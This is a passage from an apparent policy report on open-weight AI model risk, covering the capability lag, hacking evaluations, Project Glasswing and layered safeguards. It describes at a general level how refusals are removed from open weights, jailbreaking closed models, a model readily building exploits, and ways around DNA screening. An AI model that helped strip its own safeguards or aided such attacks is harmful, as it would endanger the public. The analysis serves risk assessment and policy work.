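| 8th | 148 | 5% | 48% |
| 9th | 155 | 5% | 55% |
| 10th | 163 | 5% | 63% |

If society could cope with a danger of up to 150, the ninth release would push the danger past that limit, and its publisher could truthfully say that the release had added only 5%. The publisher might not even detect that increase. Some results in the gpt-oss study have margins of error several percentage points wide, so ten publishers in a row could each report no clear increase.

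NTIA's third condition has this effect because every release becomes part of the baseline for the next. The condition is useful to a lawmaker asking what a new restriction could still prevent, but it is a poor measure of how much danger has built up. Wallace and colleagues warn that their own method has the same problem. They write that a series of releases could push open-weight models to high or critical levels without any clear jump, so developers should also consider absolute risk.

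The best models may already be close to one another in practical biology know-how. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that the best models on OpenAI's test of this know-how, open and closed, came within five percentage points of the estimated human expert score. When the best models are this close, each adds almost nothing to what the others already offer, although any of them might greatly help an amateur who has no expert to ask.

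The obvious remedy is to compare every release with one fixed baseline. Tse and colleagues combine fixed and moving standards. They want the most intensive testing for open-weight models that exceed the best closed ones, and lighter measures for models well below that level. This rule alone would loosen over time, because a model that matched the best closed model last year might be well below this year's best without having lost any ability. But they also set red lines at which a release should stop, and they want developers to review periodically whether accumulated capability gains call for a different threshold.

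The limit of 150 can also change. Tse and colleagues think the acceptable level of risk depends on how well society can withstand attacks, and that open weights may help by letting defenders adapt models and run them on their own computers. If defences improve by 5% with each release, the total danger need not grow. The objection also assumes that every release adds danger, but ten models with the same ability under different brand names add roughly nothing after the first.

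### "Someone else will publish it"

A company whose model is no better than one already public can argue that withholding it would change very little. Attackers can choose the best model available to them, so the danger depends mainly on that model and much less on how many weaker ones exist.

The reply is convincing for many current releases. Ergo scores below Kimi K3.1 Pro on both of Amazon's programming tests, and Kimi's weights were public four weeks earlier. An attacker choosing between them probably gained little from Ergo, unless Ergo is easier to run or alter. Wallace and colleagues list ease of running and fine-tuning among the things test scores don't measure.

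Companies can also argue that an equal model *will* be public soon. This argument is weaker, because refusing to publish still delays the added risk. Suppose a model adds a 2% chance of catastrophe per year while it is the only public model of its kind, and a rival would publish an equal model after three months. Publishing now adds about 0.5%. If the rival would need three years, publishing now adds about 6%. Whether a delay of a few months matters depends on what defenders do in that time.

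If Kimi K3.1 Pro had no equal among open-weight models, as Raschka's ranking suggests, Moonshot couldn't use the reply for it and could point only to closed models. The reply also becomes circular when every publisher relies on it. Each of the seven publishers named earlier might correctly believe that its own refusal would achieve nothing because the other six would go ahead, yet if all seven refused, there would be no equal model to point to. The reply is therefore an argument against one company holding back alone. It is weaker against an agreement among all seven, and its strength against a law depends on how many of them the law can reach.

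In Washington, the usual reply is a warning about China. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, observes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese and wants the United States to make safer ones a national priority. Safer American models might help businesses that switch to them, but a determined attacker could still download the Chinese ones.

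### Closed models as the baseline

Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed model is safe, and recommend checking how well its safeguards work. People do get round them. NTIA notes that users can trick a closed model with cleverly worded requests (jailbreaks) or weaken its safeguards through the developer's own fine-tuning service. The developer may also not recognise when a model is being misused for hacking, since a criminal and a security engineer can both ask it to find flaws in code.

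The more easily attackers can misuse closed models, the less an open release adds to the danger. In the gpt-oss study, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 without refusals, which is the most an attacker could hope to get from o3. A real attacker would have to keep tricking o3, perhaps for months, without OpenAI noticing and closing the account. The study may therefore have understated what gpt-oss added for somebody with a long project in biology. Any understatement would be smaller for someone who needs a single answer.

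A closed model that hardly anyone can use is an even worse baseline. The House Homeland Security Committee cites an American developer's finding that Z.ai's newest model was comparable to Mythos Preview at building complete exploits. Mythos Preview is an American model that was considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Ordinary criminals never had access to it, so its existence did not reduce what Z.ai's release added to their capabilities.

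Open releases can also make closed models less safe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that attackers may study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, which is harder to do through a closed developer's monitored service. An assessor who counts all misuse of closed models as existing danger would then miss some of the harm that open releases cause.

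Closed weights can also leak. Kapoor and colleagues recount that in 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who accepted a non-commercial licence, and somebody quickly leaked them. Capabilities can spread even when the weights stay secret. According to the House committee, federal investigations found that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect answers from closed American models and reproduce their capabilities.

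Theft and copying mostly benefit organisations that already have money and skill, though. A government that steals a model's weights has good reason to keep them to itself, so the theft adds one well-equipped holder to *N*, whereas publication adds everyone who can run the model. If a state would probably steal the weights anyway, keeping them closed does little to protect against that state but may still keep them from a small group that wants to start an epidemic. That protection lasts until a thief publishes the weights or another developer releases an equally capable model.

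## The months between closed and open models

The most capable models have so far been closed, and open-weight models have matched them some months later, a delay called the capability lag. During the lag, anyone who wants to use a dangerous new ability has to get it from a company that can monitor them and close their account, and defenders can see what attackers will soon be able to do. On this view, a closed model's safeguards only have to hold until society has prepared. After that, it matters much less that anyone can remove the safeguards from the open model that catches up.

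### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls this interval an "adaptation buffer". She agrees with the pessimists that somebody will attempt an attack and that a single attack could be catastrophic, but she doubts that the answer is to permanently prevent dangerous models from spreading.

Toner's reason is that although training the best model in the world gets more expensive every year, the cost of matching a given level of ability falls quickly once somebody has reached it. Helping a novice hack a power grid takes a fixed level of ability, so more and more people will be able to afford a model that can do it. She compares this to a world in which building a nuclear bomb takes less uranium each year. Controls would become more invasive and less effective, and inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone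 with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had already argued that controlling which systems exist and who gets them becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. It urged governments to also work on adaptation, which it defines as reducing the expected harm from an ability that has spread to a given extent. Adaptation addresses the pessimists' fifth premise, that the rest of society can't stop or absorb an attack, but not the first four.

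Toner's buffer begins when people can clearly forecast a dangerous ability, which can be before any model has it, and ends when the ability is widely available. If forecasters predict the ability six months before the first closed model has it, and open models take another five months to catch up, the buffer is eleven months. Better testing and forecasting can therefore lengthen the buffer, as can delaying open releases, and Toner supports both.

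### The British measurements

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the lag for hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI gave open and closed models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding flaws in software. The easiest 18 need only a technical background, and the hardest eight need more than ten years of security experience. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai published in June, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it.

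AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps in a fixed order, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Each model had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model released a little under seven months earlier. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025.

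A full run on the network cost about $85 with either of two Claude Opus models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could make about 70 with V4-Pro, although V4-Pro didn't get as far. On short tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost 28 cents. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, and AISI ran the open models on other companies' computers, so the real costs may differ. But the figures suggest that when open models catch up to closed ones in an ability, it becomes cheaper to use as well as harder to monitor.

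The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI has only a few such networks, so it treats the seven-month figure as weaker evidence than the four-month one. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. The tests measured only hacking ability. Most importantly, the open models matched closed ones released before April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen. Open models could take more or less time to match those jumps.

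### The American assessment and the joint test of Kimi K3

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) came to similar conclusions with different tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) finds the model as good at hacking as a closed model from February 2026, four months before GLM-5.2, and as capable overall as one from December 2025. Z.ai had described its model's coding as roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on CAISI's own private programming test, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. A developer's own scores can therefore make the lag look shorter than it is.

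CAISI tested GLM-5.2 without removing its refusals. The model refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it refused none of ten requests to build a working exploit (a program that takes advantage of a software flaw). Someone who didn't mention a criminal purpose wouldn't have needed to undo the model's alignment to get this help.

The two institutes then jointly tested Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot published its weights in July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models. The institutes also gave the models 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The most capable models turned an average of 20 of them into full exploits that let an attacker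 run any code, while Kimi K3 produced no full exploits. The testers had switched off the American models' external safeguards, so those models' results reflect what developers and selected partners can use rather than what ordinary customers get.

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten runs, while the best closed models did so in six or seven. If each run had an independent 10% chance of success, an attacker who made ten runs would have about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of succeeding at least once. One success in ten runs is weak evidence that the true rate is 10%, and a real company might notice the first failed attempt. Still, open models can become good enough to succeed occasionally months before they match the average performance of the best closed models.

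### How long is the lag now?

The research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests into a general index of ability, estimated in May 2026 that open models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January. Its *Open-weight models* lists an earlier estimate of about three months, from October 2025. The general lag therefore seems to have grown slightly, while AISI found that the lag in hacking was shrinking.

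In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model matched closed models from six to seven months earlier on hacking alone. They warn that some scores rest on only a few tests. Raschka used a different general index and counted, for each open-weight release, the days since a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score.

| Open-weight model | Weights public in | Ability tested | Lag |
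|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Attack on a simulated network | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Overall | 6 months |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Overall | 95 days |
| GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months, counted back from October |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | Overall | 64 days |
| Ergo | December 2026 | Overall | 175 days |

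Part of the disagreement comes from the date people count from. The lag grows by a day every day until the next strong open release, and then drops. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind by 3 December. Epoch's figure for the lag in hacking would be four to six months if counted from GLM-5.3's release instead of from October.

An open model can also be only a little behind closed models overall but much further behind in a particular skill. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3 was only about three months behind, but it built none of the full exploits that the best closed models could build. However, Kimi K3.1 Pro, published a little over three months later, more than doubled Kimi K3's score on the test described earlier, Moonshot's own test of exploiting real flaws. Epoch's October estimate doesn't include Kimi K3.1 Pro.

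### What makes the lag longer or shorter

Computing power is one cause of the gap. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, where most of the leading open-weight models come from. Chinese developers have fewer chips for training and for the many small experiments that come before it. But Amazon has plenty of chips, and its model Ergo was further behind than Kimi K3.1 Pro, so a company's priorities matter too.

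Distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers, shortens the lag. The stronger model may have needed millions of attempts to learn how to solve a kind of problem, but the weaker one can imitate finished solutions. This is why it would be worth creating the fraudulent accounts that the House committee described. A developer can distil only from a model it can access, so closed developers can slow their followers by catching such accounts or limiting who may use their best models.

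Holding back the best models also makes the lag harder to interpret. Raschka counts from the day a closed model became publicly available, and he notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. His figures therefore leave out the extra months that selected defenders get when only they can use a model. Nobody outside the company gets that time to prepare if it keeps the model entirely secret, however long the model stays ahead.

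Open developers can also add to the lag, as Z.ai did when it held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks. Attackers who have only a home computer must wait longer, though perhaps not much longer. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a home graphics card matched the frontier within a year.

### Project Glasswing

The lag helps only if defenders can use the closed model and act on what they learn. Anthropic tried to arrange this with Mythos Preview, which it judged too dangerous for general release because no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent its misuse. Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing on 7 April with eleven other organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. The project gave defenders the model first so that they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had anything similar.

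Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners used the model to find more than 10,000 flaws in a month that they rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

Repairs went much more slowly, especially in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. By 22 May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Some asked Anthropic to send reports less often. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, so the backlog came more from the number of flaws and the shortage of people than from the difficulty of any one repair.

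Anthropic (2026) also publishes a running count for open-source software, covering flaws of every severity that Mythos Preview and its other models have found.

| Stage | Findings by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
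| Patched | 629 |

After almost seven months, maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. About 28,000 other possible flaws had not been reported to a maintainer or reviewed by an outside party. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports without an outside review, so some may be false alarms. Its count of patches may be too low, since maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it.

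In June, Schneier (2026) objected in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures it wouldn't explain. He also denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws. CAISI's tests suggest it was at least better at exploiting them. It scored 57% on the browser exploits to GPT-5.5's 41%, though GPT-5.5 did slightly better on a set of hacking puzzles. If other models could find the same flaws, some attackers may have been able to find them too, and the partners' advantage was smaller than it looked.

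In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) checked Anthropic's public records nearly five months into the project. The main page listed 421 patched flaws, but the detailed list showed only 202. Anthropic's model had rated 91.5% of one group of flaws high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. In 18 cases, somebody had patched the flaw before Anthropic reported it. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, but anyone could repeat these simple comparisons. They suggest that the totals exaggerate the danger the project found, but not that most of its findings were false.

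The open-source count leaves out the partners' repairs to their own products. The project probably did the most good there, because companies can fix their own code without waiting for a volunteer. Anthropic's business customers patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks using a weaker model already for sale.

The head start lasted less than five months if it ended when GLM-5.3's weights came out on 28 August. Writing for Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) say in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models with similar abilities "have now arrived". Epoch's index still put GLM-5.3 slightly below Mythos Preview. Glasswing made some widely used software safer in that time, but most of the open-source flaws it had reported were still unpatched two months after the head start ended.

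Most organisations were never partners, and even partners couldn't count on keeping their access. According to Fluid Attacks, a security company, American export controls interrupted access to Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 in June, and Anthropic restored it first to a set of American organisations. Defenders gained a second source in November, when OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* announced a specialised security model, with access for defenders the company trusts.

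### When repairs take longer than the lag

Finding a flaw protects users only once they install the fix. Suppose an open model catches up five months after a closed one. Partners take one month to find a flaw, the maintainer takes three months to fix it, and users take two more to install the fix. Users are then exposed for one month. If the lag shrinks to three months, they are exposed for three. Once the whole process takes longer than the lag, each further month cut from the lag adds a month of exposure.

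Publishing a fix can also help attackers by showing them where the flaw was. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) showed that an open-weight model could use Mozilla's published fixes to attack six recent versions of Firefox before users received them. The same approach failed against Chrome. The paper recommends keeping fixes private until they are ready to install, and shipping them faster. A head start that produces thousands of fixes therefore creates new risks wherever people are slow to update.

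Some organisations will be slow to update their systems whatever the software companies do. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Papadatos, a critic of open releases, who points out that a hospital can't adapt as fast as a ransomware gang, which can change tactics in a week. A hospital may have to test an update on medical equipment first, or may own machines whose maker no longer supports them.

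*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) is more hopeful. So many critical flaws became public in October 2026 that people called the month "Black October", and the specialists who respond to attacks were under strain. Lambert thinks this looks like the system working, because more people and money are going into repairs. He expects the number of newly discovered flaws to level off, but only after a long time. If he is right, the months after open models catch up are the most dangerous, and a longer lag would allow more repairs before then.

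Defenders might also keep an advantage after the first lag ends, because they could always use the newest closed models against attackers who have older open ones. Toner thinks this can partly work in some cases. It works best where the defence is software that a company can update centrally, such as an email filter. It helps less for a water utility that has to replace old equipment.

### Defences that take years

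Pandemic defences take even longer to build. Toner's suggestions include stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for outbreaks, screening DNA orders, and developing vaccines and antivirals that work against many pathogens. A government could fill a warehouse with masks within a few months, and requiring DNA suppliers to screen their orders would take about as long as passing a law. A universal flu vaccine needs years of research and trials, and even a successful one would protect only against flu.

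None of the lag estimates above measures biology separately. As noted earlier, the best open and closed models scored within a few points of each other on practical laboratory know-how, which suggests that the lag in biology may be short. A lag of four or even ten months would leave time for only the quickest defences. The rest have to begin long before a closed model becomes dangerous, which is why Toner wants the buffer to start when the danger is forecast. When she wrote, she thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to doing so.

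Toner accepts that adaptation might fail. New techniques might suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking, which would end the buffer without a new release. She is also pessimistic about adapting if fast AI progress brings several new threats within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval. She doesn't extend the argument to AI takeover, because people have long experience adapting to dangerous tools but none living with machines more capable than themselves.

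## Safeguards outside the model

Someone who has removed a model's alignment still needs a computer to run it on, and may need materials, targets and time. Other people control some of these. Petropoulos and colleagues therefore want to combine technical safeguards for open-weight models with new standards and a better-prepared society. This approach, called safety in layers or defence in depth, relies on several safeguards, none of which has to be perfect.

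The table lists eight layers, roughly in the order an attacker would meet them.

| Layer | Who runs it | In place in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to publish | The developer | Yes, with little outside control |
| Staged release | The developer, sometimes with government testers | Sometimes, for days or weeks |
| Model-sharing sites | Hugging Face and similar sites | Partly, but altered copies are easy to find |
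| Rented computing power | Cloud and hosting companies | Partly, mostly under the companies' own rules |
| Refusals | The developer, through training | Yes, until someone removes them |
| Bottlenecks | DNA suppliers, software companies, volunteer maintainers | Partly, and often voluntarily |
| Detection | Security teams, police, public health agencies | Partly |
| Response | Hospitals, repair teams, governments | Partly |

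### Before anyone can download the weights

A developer can keep a model's weights from all outsiders only by not publishing them, and even then they could be stolen. Companies mostly decide whether to publish for commercial reasons. In April 2026, ChinaTalk reported in *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* that Chinese developers were turning away from open releases, and it doubted that the state would spend the billions needed to reverse the trend. But Moonshot and Z.ai then published the weights of their strongest models yet. Developers also tend to decide without public evidence of what an altered copy could do. When Casper and colleagues reviewed the field, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model they knew of whose developer had reported testing a harmfully fine-tuned version before release.

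In a staged release, a developer widens access gradually, perhaps from a few testers to customers of its own service and then to anyone who wants to download the model. During the early stages, the developer can watch for unexpected uses and still change the safeguards or cancel the release. One stage could be a service that lets outsiders fine-tune the model on the developer's computers. Casper and colleagues note that the developer would usually not block harmful training data at this stage, because it wants to see what people would do with the downloaded version. But a careful attacker would wait for the download, so the trial would mostly reveal misuse by careless users.

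The stages so far have been short. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July (Sharma, 2026, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*). Z.ai's delay with GLM-5.3 was two weeks. That is enough time for a government institute to test a model, but hardly enough to act on the results, since serious software flaws in Project Glasswing took two weeks to patch on average.

Staged release would be more effective if each stage ended when a condition was met instead of on a set date. A developer could search widely used software with its new model, report the flaws, and publish the weights once maintainers had fixed most of the serious ones. But after seven months, maintainers had patched only about 12% of the flaws Anthropic reported, so a strict condition could delay a release for years. A company that waited would also lose customers to competitors that released sooner.

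Casper and colleagues also discuss technical ways to release only part of a model. A developer could publish most of the weights and keep the rest on its own server, so every token needs a round trip to the server. This slows the model down, and attackers can easily reconstruct the missing part if it is small. Encryption that lets people run a model without reading its weights is practical only for models with tens of millions of weights, and Kimi K3 is tens of thousands of times larger. A developer could also tie a model to particular secure chips, but needing specialised hardware would put off many users. None of these methods lets anyone run the whole model independently, as an ordinary open-weight release would, but Casper and colleagues treat them as possible steps towards one.

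### Getting a copy and running it

Most people get open-weight models from a sharing site, which can refuse to host altered copies. Hugging Face has content rules, but Casper and colleagues report that such sites struggle to identify the models that break their rules. The number of models is part of the problem. In *Two Loops*, Luong (2026) counted more than 100,000 models on Hugging Face derived from Alibaba's Qwen family alone. Software can determine from a model's weights which model it was derived from, so a site could find renamed copies of a model it had removed. But ancestry doesn't show whether a new derivative is harmful, so somebody has to test it.

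China puts more pressure on its hosts. According to *Institutionalising open source*, the internet regulator's recurring enforcement campaigns now cover open-source communities. The regulator can penalise hosts that don't verify users' identities or are slow to remove problem models and datasets.

If one site bans an altered model, people can still share it elsewhere. Even the largest models aren't too big to share, since 2.8 terabytes take about two and a half days to download at 100 megabits per second. Removing altered copies from the main sites would therefore mostly deter casual users.

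Running a frontier model is harder than downloading it, because most people would have to rent a server or pay a hosting company. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that the firms providing access to models are often in the best position to act against misuse. But a company that only rents out machines sees much less of what its customers do than one that runs the model for them, and a few hours of fine-tuning to remove refusals look like any other fine-tuning.

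Cloud companies have their own terms of use, but the law adds little. In 2024 the American government proposed requiring them to identify foreign customers and report those who trained large models that could be used for malicious hacking. The rule never took effect, and it would have missed most tampering because removing refusals takes far less computing than training a large model. Cloud safeguards also fail if the attacker uses a stolen account, finds a host in a country that doesn't check, or owns suitable machines. They are most useful against people who need the largest models and have little money, and do almost nothing to stop people who can do what they want with a model that fits on a laptop.

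The attacker next faces the model's own refusals, and can usually remove them easily. Kim (2026), in *The Open-Weight Problem*, sees more promise in work on pretraining. In one experiment, adding documents about well-behaved AI to the pretraining text cut a model's rate of misaligned behaviour from 45% to 9%, and much of the effect survived ordinary post-training. This approach could make good behaviour harder to remove, but ordinary post-training is an easier test than a deliberate attempt to remove it.

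### From a plan to an attack

An attacker who wants to cause an epidemic has to obtain a pathogen, and one way is to order pieces of its DNA from companies that make genetic sequences for researchers. In DNA synthesis screening, the supplier compares each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and checks who the customer is. If an order matches, a specialist decides whether the customer has a legitimate reason for it. The specialist would probably approve an order from a hospital laboratory developing a vaccine, but should refuse one from an unknown buyer with a private address.

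Screening orders for synthetic DNA works equally well whether the buyer's instructions came from an altered model, a closed model or a textbook, because it checks the physical product. Many large suppliers belong to an industry group whose members agree to screen. In the United States, a 2024 federal framework asked scientists with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screen, but it did not cover people spending their own money. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework.

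In the MIT study that Amodei cites, nearly every supplier fulfilled a dangerous order, which suggests that existing screening is easy to get past. A buyer may divide an order among suppliers that don't share information about orders, or choose one that doesn't screen. Some laboratories can also make short sequences on their own machines. AI can also redesign a dangerous protein so that its sequence no longer resembles the original. Microsoft researchers reported in 2025 that screening programs missed many such redesigns. After the programs' makers updated them, they still missed about 3% of the redesigns most likely to work.

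The market share of suppliers that screen orders is a misleading measure of how much protection screening provides. Suppose suppliers with 80% of the market screen every order perfectly. Screening would stop 80% of attackers if they chose suppliers at random, but an attacker who knows which suppliers don't screen can avoid it completely. The last few suppliers to adopt screening therefore matter more than the many that adopt it earlier. A legal requirement would help most if it covered every supplier, including those abroad and the makers of the laboratory machines.

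For hacking, the corresponding bottleneck is the need for a software flaw. Once a flaw is patched, attackers can't exploit it, however capable their model is. Software companies and volunteers write the patches, and this safeguard fails when they are slow to write them or users are slow to install them.

Detection is harder with open weights because nobody else can see what people ask a model on their own machines. Police and security teams have to look for traces outside the model, such as suspicious purchases, an accomplice who talks, or strange traffic on a company's network. AISI's simulated network lacked the monitoring that well-defended companies have. The first sign of an attack with a pathogen may be patients in a hospital, and by then it is too late to prevent the attack and a response can only limit the harm.

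Response reduces the damage from successful attacks rather than their number. A hospital with offline backups might recover from ransomware in days, and an early quarantine might keep an outbreak small. Good response teams can still fail when too many attacks happen at once, because the same specialists have to deal with all of them.

### Multiplying the layers

Suppose refusals let through 50% of attempts, a hosting company's checks let through 20%, DNA screening 30% and detection 40%. If the layers fail independently, the share of attempts that succeed is

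0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.012, or 1.2%.

The rates in this example are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose that out of 1,000 attempts, 500 get past the model's refusals, 100 past the host, 30 past the DNA supplier and 12 past detection. If everyone removes the refusals, 24 attempts succeed instead of 12, but the remaining layers still stop 97.6%. The example shows why people who favour layered safeguards don't think removable alignment rules out safe outcomes.

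Whether 2.4% is tolerable depends on how many people try and how much harm a success would do. Removing the refusals raises the chance that at least one attempt succeeds from 11% to 22% with ten independent attempts, and from 70% to 91% with 100. For an attack that could kill millions, all of these probabilities would be too high, and the outer layers would have to be much more effective than in the example. Society already tolerates far higher success rates for ordinary fraud.

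In practice, some attackers remove the refusals and others don't. Let *r* be the share who use an altered copy. The first layer then lets through

*r* + (1 − *r*) × 0.5.

If *r* is 20%, the first layer lets through 60% of attempts and 1.44% succeed overall. If *r* is 100%, it lets through every attempt and 2.4% succeed. An assessor should therefore count a removable layer as stopping some attempts, but none by people who remove it. For fraud, *r* may be fairly low, because many scammers use whatever tool is easiest to get. For a planned epidemic, it is probably close to 100%. A developer that measured refusals on the published model and used the 50% figure for both would understate the danger of an epidemic by about half.

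### When one attacker gets past several layers

Multiplying the rates is correct only if each rate applies to the attempts that got past the earlier layers. Testers usually measure each layer separately on a mix of all attackers, but the people who get past one layer are not a random sample of that mix. Someone clever enough to deceive a hosting company may also be good at deceiving a DNA supplier.

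Suppose a tenth of the attempts come from skilled people who get past any layer 90% of the time, while the average rates at which all attempts get past the four layers are still 50%, 20%, 30% and 40%. A tester looking at one layer at a time would notice no difference from the first example. But the skilled attackers would get past all four layers about 66% of the time (0.9^4), and the others about 0.4% of the time.

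| | Refusals in place | Refusals removed by everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Layers fail independently | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| A tenth of attempts come from skilled attackers | 7.0% | 8.2% |

Correlation makes the whole system almost six times weaker than estimated by multiplication. It also makes alignment matter less. Removing refusals no longer doubles the number of successes, because most of the attackers they stopped would have failed at a later layer anyway. In this example, the outer layers offer little protection against the skilled tenth of attackers, who account for more than 90% of successes while refusals are in place.

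Layers can also fail together for reasons other than skill. A single country might have lax hosting companies, DNA suppliers that don't screen orders, and weak police. A user can also use an altered model to get past the other layers, for instance by having it write convincing answers to a supplier's questions. If this raised the chances of getting past the other three layers from 20%, 30% and 40% to 30%, 40% and 50%, then 6% of attempts would succeed, five times the original 1.2%, because removing the model's refusals would weaken the other layers as well as eliminate one.

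The best outer layers are therefore those that are hard to get around even with cleverness or a model's advice. Patching a flaw stops experts and amateurs alike from using it, whereas a clever person, or one with a model's help, may get past a check that depends on a convincing story. Adding another filter that the same skilled attacker can switch off would improve the calculated odds of stopping an attack but add very little real protection.

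### What export controls can reach

Governments could strengthen several of these layers by law. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once weights are public, but that export controls can still work "at the right chokepoints". Possible chokepoints include chips, weights that are still secret, and access to company-hosted models, but not weights that have already been downloaded.

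American export rules make published weights especially hard to control because they generally don't apply to technology that anyone can obtain and pass on without restriction. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that companies could store such weights outside a group of favoured countries only if they were headquartered in that group and used data centres that met strict security standards. Open-weight models were exempt, and *The Open Weight Paradox* counts this exemption among three provisions that made the rule largely symbolic. The Trump administration withdrew the rule later in 2025.

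Under the exemption, a company might need a licence to send a controlled model's weights to one foreign customer, while weights that anyone could download fell outside the control. The rule could slow the theft or sale of closed weights, but not the downloading of open weights, which an attacker could get most easily.

The government's legal authority to restrict access to hosted models is also uncertain. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to get a licence before giving foreigners access to two families of models, an order that Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls unprecedented. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog questions whether using a hosted model counts as receiving the technology behind it, since regulators had classified cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. Even if courts uphold the order,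 it does not restrict models that people run themselves.

A future rule could require a licence before publication, but Just Security sees two problems with applying export controls to open models. Developers would have to check the identity of everyone who downloaded a model, which would end open access. The controls would also do little about misuse at home, because no export takes place when an American terrorist downloads an American model.

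Such a rule might also conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably doesn't protect weights, but that restricting open releases would be a prior restraint. This means requiring official permission to publish, which American courts rarely allow. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends building speech protections into any licensing system anyway. In film licensing cases, courts have required quick decisions and prompt review by a judge. A licensing system for weights with those protections might survive a court challenge, but regulators would have to show quickly that a particular model was dangerous.

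Chips are the easiest to control, because they are physical and few companies make the best ones. Restricting them slows foreign developers and can lengthen the lag between closed and open models, but it also gives those developers a reason to publish their weights. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes China's support for open weights as a deliberate response to its shortage of computing power. American chip controls may therefore make Chinese models both weaker and more open.

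Export rules can even weaken another safeguard. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, argue that regulations meant to stop the spread of biological weapons may be increasing the risk. For example, a company may test its models less thoroughly because it needs a licence to share sensitive biological information with a foreign safety researcher, even one it employs.

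### What Washington and Beijing are doing now

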